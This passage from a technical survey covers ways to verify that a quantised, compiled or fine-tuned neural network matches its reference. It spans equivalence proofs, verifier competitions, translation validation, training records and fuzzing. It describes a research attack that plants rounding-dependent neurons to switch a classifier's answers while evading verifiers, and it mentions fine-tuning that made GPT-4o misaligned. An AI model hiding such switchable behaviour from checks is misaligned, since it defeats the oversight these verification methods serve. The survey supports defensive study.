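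α,β-CROWN could give a guarantee for only 10 of the 40 copies, and never at a lower δ than VeryDiff. For three copies, both tools succeeded only at δ = 0.9999999, which leaves very few inputs covered.

δ-Top-1 equivalence in effect adds every input on which the reference is unsure to D, and allows any answer there. That excludes many of the small-margin inputs most sensitive to rounding, such as Rane's photograph of a golden retriever. As with any declared region, the developer should report the share of ordinary inputs left out.

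### Verifying quantised networks

Quantising creates further difficulties if the copy rounds its activations as well as its weights. Suppose a format stores numbers in steps of 0.1, up to 24.5. It stores 3.75 as 3.8, a *rounding error* of 0.05, and 30 as 24.5, a *clipping error* of 5.5.

Quantisation turns the two straight pieces of a ReLU into a staircase. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, note that an 8-bit neuron has 256 steps. A solver needs ten yes-or-no variables to describe it exactly, while an ordinary ReLU needs one. Exact verifiers for quantised networks exist, but they are slow and scale poorly.

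The alternative is to enclose the staircase-shaped graph of the rounding function in a strip. Rounding moves a value by at most half a step, so the strip can be narrow where no clipping occurs. QEBVerif, a verifier from 2023, first computes approximate bounds on the difference between the original and the quantised network. If these are too loose, it uses an exact solver.

In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) use zonotopes and treat rounding and clipping as a single operation, which introduces one error term per neuron instead of two. They also developed a slower version that adds constraints to the zonotope, for example that a neuron's output cannot be negative.

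Both versions were compared with QEBVerif's more precise approximate method on the collision-avoidance networks. In the two smallest sets of boxes, the slower version gave bounds 70 to 85% narrower on average than QEBVerif's and took 65 to 80% less time. In larger boxes, QEBVerif's bounds were tighter. The plain version was nearly 300 times as fast as QEBVerif on average, and its bounds were still usable.

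Debbas and colleagues follow the two networks separately and subtract at the end, while QEBVerif tracks the difference throughout. That probably explains why the advantage reverses as the box grows. In a small box, few neurons are unstable, so separate formulas lose little precision. In a larger box, more neurons are unstable, and the unrelated error terms accumulate as they do in a product network.

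The tool *SimCert* (2026) also follows the original and compressed networks in pairs. It provides probabilistic certificates of similarity, which are weaker than a proof for every input.

### Correcting disagreements at run time

When a proof fails because the networks actually differ, the developer can still use the copy if the device can detect answers that might be wrong. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen built CoMPAQt to do this. It calculates in advance the highest confidence the quantised copy can have while disagreeing with the reference.

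Their small example has two classes, and the copy rounds numbers to multiples of 1/15. For the input (0.7, 0), the reference calculates the first class's score as 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.63, which is 0. The second class scores 0.01 and wins. The copy rounds 0.9 up to 14/15 and 0.7 up to 11/15, which gives a first score of 0.054, and then rounds that up to 0.067. The first class therefore wins by about 0.057. For the input (0.8, 0), both networks choose the first class, and the copy's lead is larger, at about 0.12.

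For each class c, CoMPAQt looks for the largest lead that the copy g can give to c on an input where the reference f chooses something else:

d_c = the maximum of g_c(x) − (the highest other score of g at x), over every x where g chooses c and f does not

In the example, d for the first class must be at least 0.057. The device checks the copy's lead on each new input. If the lead is greater than d_c, the reference would have given the same answer, so the device can accept the copy's answer without running the reference. Otherwise, the device runs a more precise copy and checks again. A typical sequence is 8 bits, 12 bits, 16 bits, and finally the 32-bit reference.

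δ-Top-1 equivalence uses the reference's confidence, which a device can learn only by running the reference. CoMPAQt's test uses the copy's own lead, which is available as soon as the copy has run. Its guarantee also covers every possible input, and not only boxes around chosen examples.

Finding d_c is a large optimisation problem over both networks. CoMPAQt replaces the steps of each staircase with a strip and limits the difference between paired neurons, much as differential verification does. In a test on a small network for credit data with 16-bit copies, these limits reduced the average d_c from 5.54 to 0.23. A solver that stops early can report too large a value, but this only makes the device run extra checks.

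Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested the method on small networks, such as ones with two layers of 50 neurons. Computing the bounds typically took one to two hours per network. On average, the bounds confirmed 54.7% of test inputs for 8-bit copies, 90.4% for 12-bit copies and 99.2% for 16-bit copies.

The bounds left many correct answers unconfirmed. On digits, 8-bit copies of the network with two layers of 50 neurons agreed with the reference on about 98.7% of test images, but the bounds confirmed this for only 7 to 14%. The device then has to repeat most of its work at higher precision, so it saves more by starting at 12 bits.

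Across the test networks, a sequence starting at 8 bits needed on average less than a quarter of the reference's computation for multiplications. It needed about twice as much as an ordinary 8-bit copy, which comes with no guarantee.

The researchers also simulated 10,000 encounters between two aircraft, in which a network chose a manoeuvre every second for five minutes. One different choice changes the aircraft's position and therefore all the later inputs. With ordinary 8-bit copies, the flight paths differed from the reference's by an average of 72,104 feet, or about 22 kilometres. Even with 16-bit copies, the average difference was 4,669 feet. With CoMPAQt, every path matched the reference's, and multiplication took less than a sixth as much computation as in the reference.

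This guarantee requires the device to store the reference as a fallback. For devices without room for it, CoMPAQt can instead try several low-precision copies in turn. If none has a large enough lead, the device still returns an answer but warns that the reference might disagree. On the credit data, four 8-bit copies of a different small network together agreed with the reference on 99.97% of test inputs, compared with 99.48% for a single ordinary copy.

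## Where the proofs stop applying

Most of the proofs described so far assume a small network, a limited set of inputs and exact arithmetic. Language models in everyday use meet none of these conditions. Some obstacles are mathematical, and faster computers will not remove them. Others arise because the program a company runs differs slightly from the network the verifier analysed.

### Why some pairs are hard to compare

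In 2021, Teuber and colleagues proved that checking two ReLU networks for ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, so it is as hard in the worst case as checking two circuits for equivalence. In 2024, Teuber and colleagues proved the same for Top-1 equivalence. They showed only that the version with a confidence threshold is at least this hard, because the usual proof of an upper bound requires piecewise linear networks and this version uses softmax, which is not piecewise linear.

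The 2024 proof turns a logic puzzle into a pair of networks. The puzzle, called 3SAT, asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as (a OR b OR NOT c). If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a ReLU network can compute the pieces:

- NOT a is 1 − a
- a OR b OR c is 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)
- The number of satisfied clauses is the sum of the clause values

A network also accepts fractions, and a = 0.5 would make both a and NOT a half true. The construction therefore adds a test for each input:

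t(a) = 0.1 − a + ReLU(2a − 1)

When *a* is between 0 and 1, this is positive only if *a* is less than 0.1 from 0 or 1. In a puzzle with two clauses, inputs that pass the test give a total above 1.8 if both clauses hold and below 1.3 if either fails.

In slightly simplified form, the first network, f, always chooses class A. The second, g, computes d, the largest of 1.8 − total and −t for every input, then gives class A the score d and class B the score −d. (ReLUs can compute a maximum, since max(p, q) = p + ReLU(q − p).) The value d is negative only when every input passes its test and the total exceeds 1.8, so g chooses class B exactly on the inputs that solve the puzzle. The networks are Top-1 equivalent if the puzzle has no solution, so a fast equivalence checker would solve every 3SAT puzzle quickly. The proof for ε-equivalence also adds an encoding of the constraints to one of the two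 networks.

Circuit checkers usually avoid the same worst case by merging internal points that are equal in both circuits. Fine-tuning typically changes most weights slightly, so after the first changed layer, few neurons compute exactly the same value in both networks, and there is almost nothing to merge.

Differential verification needs only similar values, but it too becomes harder as the weights differ more. In the 2021 experiments, ReluDiff quickly verified collision-avoidance networks whose truncated weights differed from the originals by about 0.00009 on average. On retrained copies, whose weights differed by about 0.48 on average, it exceeded the three-hour limit at tight tolerances. Freezing the early layers during fine-tuning would help, because the tracked difference stays at exactly 0 until the first changed layer.

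How a network is written also affects how hard it is to verify. The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual contest for neural network verifiers, included problems made by Relusplitter. This tool rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes its properties harder to prove (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). Rewriting g without changing its function could therefore make a pair too hard for a verifier that could handle the original.

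### Small boxes and nearly empty guarantees

In the tightest of the digit boxes from the previous section, each of the 784 pixels could vary by up to 3 brightness levels either way. Each pixel can take at most 7 of its 256 values, so the box holds roughly one in 10¹²²⁵ of all possible images. The images outside it are mostly noise, but they include ordinary pictures of the same digit. For example, moving the digit sideways by one pixel changes the brightness along its edges by far more than 3 levels. One set of competition problems defines its regions by camera movement instead, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

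A larger box covers more of the inputs people care about, but the networks often disagree somewhere inside it, as they did in most of the particle-jet problems.

Raising the confidence threshold δ makes a proof easier to obtain but less useful. VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN could certify three of the particle-jet copies only at δ = 0.9999999. At that level, the reference's top class must lead every other class by about 16.1 in the logits, compared with 2.2 at δ = 0.9. If the reference doesn't reach that confidence on any input in the box, every copy passes, including one that chooses labels at random.

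The same δ can also mean different things for different references. Multiplying all of f's logits by ten changes no label, but it raises a lead of 1.61 to 16.1. A guarantee could therefore cover most ordinary inputs for an overconfident reference and none for a cautious one. Teuber and colleagues suggest *calibration*, which trains a network to estimate its own confidence correctly, as a partial remedy.

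A *generator* is a network that produces realistic inputs from a few numbers, and a box around those numbers can be more meaningful than a box around the inputs themselves. In one set of competition problems, a generator slants a handwritten digit, and the verifier treats the generator and the classifier as a single network. The box limits the kind of slant instead of the pixels. Placing the same generator in front of f and g would let one small box cover many plausible images. But the proof would apply only to images that the generator can produce, and the verifier would have more layers to analyse.

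### When a computer adds in a different order

Most verifiers analyse a network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1.

Real-number proofs cannot establish whether a recompiled model matches its reference. The two have the same weights, so they are trivially equal in exact arithmetic. Any difference comes from rounding or from a fault in the compiled code.

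*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) proves that a verifier that is sound for the real-number network can be unsound for the program that runs it. This can happen even when a computer only adds a list of fixed numbers. If the computer may add them in any order, a verifier that computes bounds in one order can miss a result that another order produces.

They also showed how an attacker could exploit this. They added neurons to a digit classifier that compute sums like the one above, whose results depend on the precision or the order of addition, and used the results to switch the network's answers. The altered networks had an accuracy of 98.11% in some settings and 0.11% in others. One of them, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together.

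The researchers then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on these networks. All ten configurations detected the easiest of the three order-dependent switches but missed the hardest, and all ten missed the precision-dependent switch. The hardest order-dependent switch never activated in the eight environments tested, but a sound verifier should still have allowed for it.

These networks contain enormous weights chosen to exploit rounding error, so the results don't show how often ordinary models are affected. For an ordinary copy, a checker can add a bound on rounding error to the proof. If the real-number outputs differ by at most 0.08 and rounding moves each model's output by at most 0.005, the computed outputs differ by at most 0.09. This check would expose a planted switch, because the bound on its rounding error would be huge. In a deep network, though, a worst-case bound may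 be too loose to be useful.

Szász and colleagues suggest deploying the model on a system that always adds in the same order, and using a verifier that exactly matches its order, precision and rounding. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which has a fixed number of decimal places and a known maximum rounding error. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the largest and smallest results over all orders, which Szász and colleagues suspect is intractable. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses guarantees for networks that run with rounding.

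### Faults in the verifiers

In the 2026 competition, the organisers marked at least one result as incorrect for eight of the 13 tools, counting missing counterexamples as errors. Agate, a new tool, had 955 incorrect results, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one across 3,373 problems and solved 3,164. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, came second. It solved 3,108 problems and had no incorrect results.

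False proofs are hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer to most of the problems. The organisers can reject a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. To catch more of them, the competition includes 100 networks built from logic formulas, half with a solution and half without. Another set of problems contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

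Even counterexamples need careful validation. Earlier competitions allowed a small numerical tolerance on the limits of the input region, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the region, and the organisers run every counterexample in the same software. If the output misses the required violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still earns its points, but the result cannot overturn another tool's proof. A checker who finds a gap of 0.1000001 between f and g when ε is 0.1 needs a similar rule.

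Verifiers also depend on other people's solvers. Teuber and colleagues found that a solver for linear optimisation problems could return very different maxima for the same problem, depending on what it had solved before. They therefore had a second solver, which uses exact fractions, confirm that a case was impossible before discarding it. More generally, verifiers could write out checkable proofs, as many SAT solvers do. Researchers are developing such proofs for neural networks, and the competition's organisers hope to require them eventually.

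### How small the verified networks are

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. It also appeared in the 2025 competition, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The table compares some of the 2026 networks with two language models.

| Network | Approximate number of weights |
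|---|---|
| Sentence classifier (2026 competition) | 4,000 |
| Collision avoidance (2026 competition) | 13,000 |
| Vision transformers (2026 competition) | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| VGG-16 (2026 competition) | 138 million |
| GPT-2, a language model from 2019 | 124 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion |

Llama 3.3 70B is about 500 times the size of VGG-16 and more than 900,000 times the size of the larger vision transformer. At 16 bits per weight, two models of that size, f and g, would together need 280 gigabytes of memory. Ten of the 13 teams used a graphics processor with 24 gigabytes.

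The number of weights is only a rough guide to difficulty, since some of the VGG-16 problems change just one pixel and much smaller networks can be hard to verify. On six image classifiers trained to be provably robust, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. The failure rate for one classifier was 14%.

Most of the competition's problems also concern a single network. The file format for stating properties could not describe a comparison between two networks until a new version came out in 2026.

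*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers usually give up completeness to handle larger networks. NNV, a competition tool, has a method that works on larger networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. Researchers can also prove properties of one part of a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified bounds on attention in each of GPT-2's first two layers, using five text samples. GPT-2 has 12 layers, so such bounds are far from a guarantee about its output.

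### Attention and text

Language models are *transformers*, networks that use *attention* to combine information from different tokens. For each pair of tokens, the model multiplies two lists of activations together to get a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Both lists depend on the input, whereas the ReLU networks described earlier multiply each activation only by a fixed weight.

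Tracking the difference between f and g remains possible in principle. For activations q and k in f, and q′ and k′ in g,

q·k − q′·k′ = (q − q′)·k + q′·(k − k′)

Suppose each activation differs by at most 0.01 between the two models and can be as large as 10. Each product can then differ by 0.2. GPT-2 adds up 64 such products for a score and divides by 8, so the score can differ by 1.6. If one score rises by 1.6 while the others fall by 1.6, softmax can change an attention weight by a factor of up to e^3.2, or about 25. Real differences would partly cancel, but a verifier that cannot prove this has to allow for the worst case. A deep model repeats the calculation in every layer.

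The competition's vision transformers show how much researchers simplify such models before trying to verify them. The competition models have only two or three layers and use a simpler method of rescaling activations than usual. The resulting classifiers are weak, with about 60% accuracy on a ten-class task.

Text causes a separate problem because a token can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ passages of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a checker that can only query the model would have to try all of them in the worst case.

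A checker with access to the weights can draw a box around the lists of numbers that represent similar sentences. But most points in the box don't correspond to any text, and one of them may make the proof fail. The competition's sentence problems use boxes like this, each enclosing several rewordings of a sentence. The proofs cover only the small classifier in the table, not the language model that converts sentences into numbers.

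Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether any text makes a transformer give a particular answer. They considered encoders, which read a whole text and produce one result. Checking equivalence is at least as hard: an encoder matches one that rejects every text only if there is no text that it accepts. Their results depend on the assumptions:

- **No limit on text length or numerical precision.** The problem is *undecidable*, so no program can always give the right answer.
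- **A limit on text length.** The problem is decidable and NP-complete, which is comparable to finding a difference between two circuits. (It is harder if the limit can be exponentially large compared with the description of the problem.)
- **Numbers with a fixed count of bits, but text of any length.** The problem is decidable, but its running time must grow faster than any power of the problem's size in the worst case.

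Real computers use a fixed number of bits, so the first result doesn't rule out verifying deployed models. The other two describe worst cases, so particular models may be easier to verify.

Restricting the set of texts can make the problem manageable. Suppose a bank's assistant has to answer "What was the balance of my … account on …?" for 20 types of account and 365 dates, which makes 7,300 prompts. If the software always gives the same output for the same input, running both models on every prompt is a complete check without a verifier.

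### One changed token

Because a model generates each token from the ones before it, a tiny difference in probabilities can reverse an entire answer. Suppose someone asks whether to accept a job offer. The reference gives "Yes" a probability of 0.505 and "No" 0.495, and the copy reverses them. The total variation distance between the two distributions is only 0.01. But if each model outputs its most likely token and then an explanation, the reference generates reasons to accept the job and the copy generates reasons to decline it.

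When both models always choose the most likely token, agreeing at each step guarantees that they give the same answer. They start with the same prompt and choose the same first token, so they receive the same input for the second. For one prompt and a 200-token answer, a checker only has to compare the models' choices at the 200 steps of the reference's answer. But if the models choose at random between two plausible tokens at each step, there are 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) possible answers.

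Comparing finished answers can also exaggerate the number of separate disagreements. If two answers match for 20 tokens and then diverge, the remaining 180 may all differ because of one close decision. A checker can separate the cause from its consequences by giving both models the reference's answer and comparing their next-token choices at each position. Running the same test on the copy's answer shows whether the reference would have continued that text the same way.

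These tests count every disagreement equally, even though a different file name in a delete command may do more harm than a different adjective. If the specification permits a different choice at every near tie, it also permits whatever follows from that choice, so the developer may need to require agreement on the final decision or action as well.

### What surrounds the model

A proof about f and g concerns their weights, but people use a larger system. The developer usually adds a *system prompt*, standing instructions that come before the user's message. The model may call tools such as a search engine, and serving software controls how it runs. Any of these can change an answer while the weights stay the same, as the compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5 did. On some systems, even the same request can get different answers on two runs.

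Engineers can sometimes include a model's surroundings in the proof if they have equations for how those surroundings behave. Nobody has comparable equations for the results of a web search or a user's next message. In one set of competition problems, a single network contains a safety check, the controller it monitors and the equations for how the controlled system moves. The system's state is two to six numbers, and the whole network has at most about 4,000 weights.

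Cryptography can help with part of the serving problem. *NanoZK* (2026) describes how a provider can prove that it computed a model's layers as stated, so a customer could confirm that an answer came from the approved copy. For a 12-layer model with activation lists of up to 256 numbers, checking the proof took 41 seconds on one processor thread. The projected time for lists of 768 numbers, the length GPT-2 uses, is about six minutes. The developer would still need to record the system prompt, the tools and the settings for choosing tokens, and repeat the comparison when any of them changes.

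## Checking the modification step instead of the finished model

When f and g are too large to compare directly, we may still be able to check the step that turned one into the other. If every operation in that step preserves behaviour, the copy behaves like the reference. Translation validation applies this idea to compilers.

### One translation at a time

Proving a compiler correct for every program it might translate takes a great deal of work, and each revision of the compiler requires redoing the proof. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman argued in *Translation Validation* (1998) that this tends to discourage changes to a compiler's design. They proposed instead checking each translation after the compiler produces it.

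In their scheme, an analyser takes the source program and the compiled program and returns either a counterexample or a proof. A much simpler program checks the proof. Nobody has to trust the compiler, and it can change freely. But the analyser needs a mathematical description of both languages and a definition of a correct translation.

Alive2 (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to LLVM. It takes a function before and after optimisation and uses a solver to search for an input on which the optimised version is wrong. The two versions don't have to be equal. *Alive2 Part 1* (Lopes and Regehr) gives the example of a function that divides x by y, and a rewritten version that returns 8888 when y is 0. Alive2 accepts this change because the original had no defined result for y = 0. It rejects the reverse change, which would replace a defined result with an undefined one. This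 one-way relation is called *refinement*.

Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 new bugs, even though LLVM was passing those tests. Many of the tests only check for an expected instruction in the compiled code, while Alive2 covers every input.

Alive2 covers much less of an ordinary application. Compiling SQLite, a widely used database, produced about 12,200 pairs of functions that optimisation had changed. Alive2 proved 2,314 of them correct and found 38 violations. It ran out of time or memory on 2,202, and another 7,543 used features it did not support. An unproved function may still be correct. The blog post *Finding Wrong-Code Bugs in the Wild* suggests recompiling such functions with fewer optimisations until they pass, which gives slower but checked code.

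Alive2's results also depend on its solver being correct, and Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in the solver that could produce wrong answers. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, avoid this dependence by having a language model write proofs and checking them in Lean, a proof checker. Their tool gave a checked verdict on 147 of 148 LLVM transformations, half of which were invalid. It also proved ten transformations valid on which Alive2 had timed out.

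### Recompiling a model or splitting it across machines

Alive2 is slow on floating-point arithmetic and follows loops for only a limited number of passes, so it is poorly suited to the low-level code of a neural network. Researchers instead check the *computation graph*, in which each node is a whole operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and each connection carries an array of numbers. A compiler may merge operations, reorder them or divide them among processors. Each rewrite should leave the result unchanged, so a checker can compare the graphs piece by piece. For example, *Axon* (2026) describes a tool that swaps two operations only if a solver proves that the output's shape and the value of every element stay the same.

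Suppose a model multiplies the inputs (1, 2) by the weights (3, 4) and adds the products to get 3 + 8 = 11. If two processors split the work, one computes 3, the other computes 8, and they must exchange and add their results. If a programmer forgets the exchange, the processors continue with 3 and 8 instead of 11, and no error message appears.

To prove the split correct, a checker replaces the numbers, including the weights, with symbols and shows that both graphs compute x₁w₁ + x₂w₂. The proof therefore holds for any weight values. Because the checker doesn't have to work out what the trained weights do, graph checking works on models thousands of times larger than those in the verification competition.

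*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) checks a complete training step by comparing a version written for one device with a plan for running it on up to 8,192 graphics processors. The tool cuts both computation graphs into stages and shrinks the arrays before giving each stage to a solver. A theorem extends the results to the full-sized arrays. The tool caught all 14 bugs that the researchers reproduced from real training software.

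*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou et al., 2025) presents Scalify, which applies rewrite rules to both graphs and merges the parts that match, much as SAT sweeping merges gates. Language models repeat the same layer structure, so Scalify checks each distinct structure once and reuses the result. It detected 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software.

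*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares two separately written versions of a model, one from Hugging Face's Transformers library and one from vLLM, a program for serving language models quickly. The paper's tool, Emerge, runs both versions on sample inputs and looks for internal arrays with matching values. For each match, it proposes a rule that would explain it and tries to prove that rule.

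| Tool | Model | Checking time |
|---|---|---|
| TrainVerify | Llama 3 8B | 12 minutes |
| TrainVerify | Llama 3 405B | 8 hours |
| TrainVerify | DeepSeek-V3 671B | 9 hours |
| Scalify | Llama 3.1 8B | 48 seconds |
| Scalify | Llama 3.1 405B | 2 minutes 37 seconds |
| Emerge | Mistral 12B | 5 minutes 50 seconds |

These times can't be compared directly. TrainVerify ran on a server with 1.34 terabytes of memory and covered the whole training step, while Scalify ran on a six-core machine with 16 gigabytes and covered only the computation that produces an answer, split over 32 processor cores.

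Scalify and Emerge also offer different guarantees. Scalify is sound if its hand-written rules are correct, but it can fail to confirm a correct graph. Emerge's verdict of "equivalent" rests partly on testing. It used 86 rules across five models, and a solver proved 64 of them. The other 22 were checked only with random tests, mostly because they involved merged operations whose inner workings Emerge cannot analyse.

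Emerge can also miss code that its sample inputs never trigger. It failed to detect three of 13 known bugs, two of them for this reason. But it found eight new problems. In one, vLLM's version of the Qwen1 model lacked a scaling step that applies only to texts beyond a certain length, so it would have matched the reference on every short prompt.

TrainVerify treats arithmetic as exact, so its proofs don't cover rounding differences. Lu and colleagues point out that a missing exchange between processors can look like rounding noise when engineers compare numbers. A proof of the graph can still rule out the missing exchange, and engineers can then measure the rounding separately.

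Some developers rely on much weaker evidence. *AdNanny* (2026), which describes a language model for advertising, reports that its developers reimplemented DeepSeek's model in different training software. They matched the settings of each operation, then took accuracy differences of less than one percentage point on three public tests as confirmation that the two versions were equivalent. Two models can score that closely and still give different answers to many of the same questions.

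### From a model to a chip

A developer may also build part of a network directly into hardware. *EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that translates a PyTorch program and a *netlist*, the list of gates and wires in a chip design, into a common form. The tool then joins the two in a miter and passes it to a solver.

Their PyTorch example multiplies two pairs of 8-bit integers and adds the products. With an 8-bit output, the solver proved the netlist equal to the PyTorch program. With a 32-bit output, it found a difference, which the researchers traced to how the hardware design extends intermediate values to more bits.

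For instance, the 8-bit pattern 11111111 represents −1. A circuit that extends it to 32 bits by copying the first bit still has −1, while one that fills the new positions with zeros has 255. The last eight bits of both results are the same, so comparing 8-bit outputs would not detect the difference. A proof of equality therefore covers only the output format chosen for the check.

The example has only 32 input bits, few enough to simulate every possible input, and a full network would contain a huge number of such calculations. In a more demanding example, the tool proved that a simple C++ sorting program matches a hardware design that sorts eight 8-bit numbers with a different algorithm, across all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs.

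### Rerunning a quantisation

Quantising changes the computation, so the quantised model need not give the same results as the reference. But if the developer used a fixed procedure, someone else can apply it to the reference and compare the resulting file with the developer's quantised model, bit by bit. The same check works for pruning by a fixed rule.

Suppose a procedure rounds each weight in the toy network f(x) = max(0, 2.3x + 1) to the nearest whole number. Rerunning it gives 2 and 1, so a copy containing 3 and 1 did not come from that procedure alone. The copy g(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) passes, even though its output is lower than the reference's for every positive x. A match shows that the copy is what the procedure produces, but not that the procedure preserved the network's behaviour. Compression or compilation can also expose behaviour that never appeared in tests of the original,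 and an exact rerun would reproduce that behaviour.

Rounding weights one at a time is easy to repeat exactly, but some quantising methods also run sample data through the model to choose their settings, and those runs may not be repeatable. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, ran prompts through Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM's default mode, alone and in batches of different sizes and orders. The logits were bit-identical in 177 of 296 comparisons. vLLM and SGLang, another serving program, also offer modes meant to give repeatable results. These modes did better on Llama, but all of them produced mismatches on Gemma 3 4B.

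Qin and colleagues define repeatability for a fixed set of weights, number formats, hardware and software. They built a serving system with a formal proof that batching and memory management do not change the logits, and its outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons. They also note that a repeatable system can compute the same wrong logits every time.

### Frozen layers and separate adapters

Developers often *freeze* some layers during fine-tuning, meaning training leaves those layers' weights unchanged. A checker can confirm this with a *hash*, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one bit almost certainly changes the hash, so matching hashes show the frozen weights are identical in f and g.

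If the first 20 layers of both models match and the models run in the same way, the outputs of those layers match too. A frozen layer after a changed one receives different inputs, so its outputs can differ even though its weights are the same. Hashing shows where the weights changed, but not which prompts will get different answers.

Adapters allow a cleaner separation. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, a common type of adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

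Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 8 columns, and A has 8 rows. B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in W. BA is a *low-rank* matrix, meaning that everything it adds to the output is a combination of eight fixed patterns.

As long as the adapter stays in a separate file, removing it recovers the reference weights W exactly, and a hash of W can confirm this. Once the developer merges the adapter into W, rounding may prevent anyone from recovering W by subtracting the adapter's update BA, so the developer should keep the original file.

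A small or low-rank change to the weights can still affect inputs far outside D. Consider a classifier with two inputs whose scores equal those inputs, so W is the identity matrix. Let A = (1, 1), and let B be the column vector with entries 0.1 and −0.1. The adapter adds 0.1(x₁ + x₂) to the first score and subtracts the same amount from the second. Every entry of BA has magnitude 0.1, and its rank is 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero change.

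| Input | Reference scores | Scores with adapter | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.1), inside D | 1, 1.1 | 1.21, 0.89 | Changes from second to first, as intended |
| (3, 3.5), outside D | 3, 3.5 | 3.65, 2.85 | Changes from second to first, undeclared |

The adapter leaves the scores unchanged only where BAx = 0, which here means x₁ + x₂ = 0. In the larger example, eight different weighted sums of the layer's 4,096 inputs would generally all have to be exactly 0, which almost never happens with ordinary activations. The size of BA limits how much this layer's output can change for an input of a given size. But later layers can amplify the change, and where the margin is small, even a slight change can alter the answer.

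A developer who wants to confine the change can keep the adapter separate and have the software apply it only to prompts in D, so that the reference itself handles all other prompts. The guarantee then depends on how accurately the program decides which prompts are in D.

### What training records can establish

Translation validation has nothing to check in fine-tuning. Each training step adjusts the weights to make the desired answers more likely, but there is no rule for what should happen to the answers on other prompts.

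A training record can still establish how the copy was made. It would list the starting weights, the examples in order, the code, the settings and the seed for any random choices. If someone repeats the run from this record under the same conditions and gets bit-identical weights, the record fully accounts for the copy. Secret extra examples or later edits to the weights would almost certainly have produced a different file.

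A full rerun takes as much computation as the original training. If the developer saved the weights and the training software's state at regular intervals, a checker can rerun only some of the stretches between saves. This takes less computation but is less reliable. If someone tampered with one of 100 stretches, rerunning ten at random has a 10% chance of including it. TrainVerify can help with a different part of the problem by proving that a training step split over many machines performs the declared calculation.

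Other work, including *Training Witnesses* (2026) and *OVIG* (2026), seeks ways to verify training without trusting the developer. *OVIG* uses *gradients*, which indicate how to adjust each weight during training. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) concerns *zero-knowledge proofs*, which can show that a computation followed stated rules without revealing private data. Such a proof would tie the modified copy to a particular dataset, but according to the paper, an audit must also establish that the claimed data and settings are accurate.

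Even a complete and accurate record of the modification doesn't show how the copy will behave. A record of the fine-tuning run that made GPT-4o misaligned would have listed examples of insecure code, but nothing in it would have indicated that the model would give harmful answers on other subjects.

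## Generating inputs with coverage guidance

When neither a proof nor a training record establishes how a copy behaves, a checker has to run f and g on the same inputs and compare the results. A standard test set is rarely enough. In *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined an 8-bit copy of a small image classifier that disagreed with its original on only 62 of 10,000 test images. They then took 500 test images on which the two models agreed, altered each one step by step, and produced a disagreement in all 500 cases.

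Searches like this borrow from *coverage-guided fuzzing*, a way of testing ordinary software.

### The loop

A plain fuzzer makes random inputs and forgets each one after trying it. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps any input that makes the program do something new, and uses it as a starting point for further changes. For two models, the procedure is:

1. Fill a pool with some ordinary inputs, called seeds.
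2. Choose an input from the pool.
3. Change it slightly (*mutate* it), and discard the result if it is not a valid input.
4. Run f and g on the new input.
5. If they differ by more than the tolerance and the input is outside D, save it as a counterexample.
6. If the run reached internal behaviour that no earlier input had reached, add the input to the pool.
7. Return to step 2 until time runs out.

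Step 6 lets the fuzzer reach rare inputs through a series of small changes. If a fault appears only when four unusual features occur together, a random change will almost never produce all four, but the fuzzer can collect them one at a time if each shows up as new behaviour. Inputs inside D are not counterexamples, but they can also join the pool, because a further mutation may move them just outside D, where a declared change is most likely to have unintended effects.

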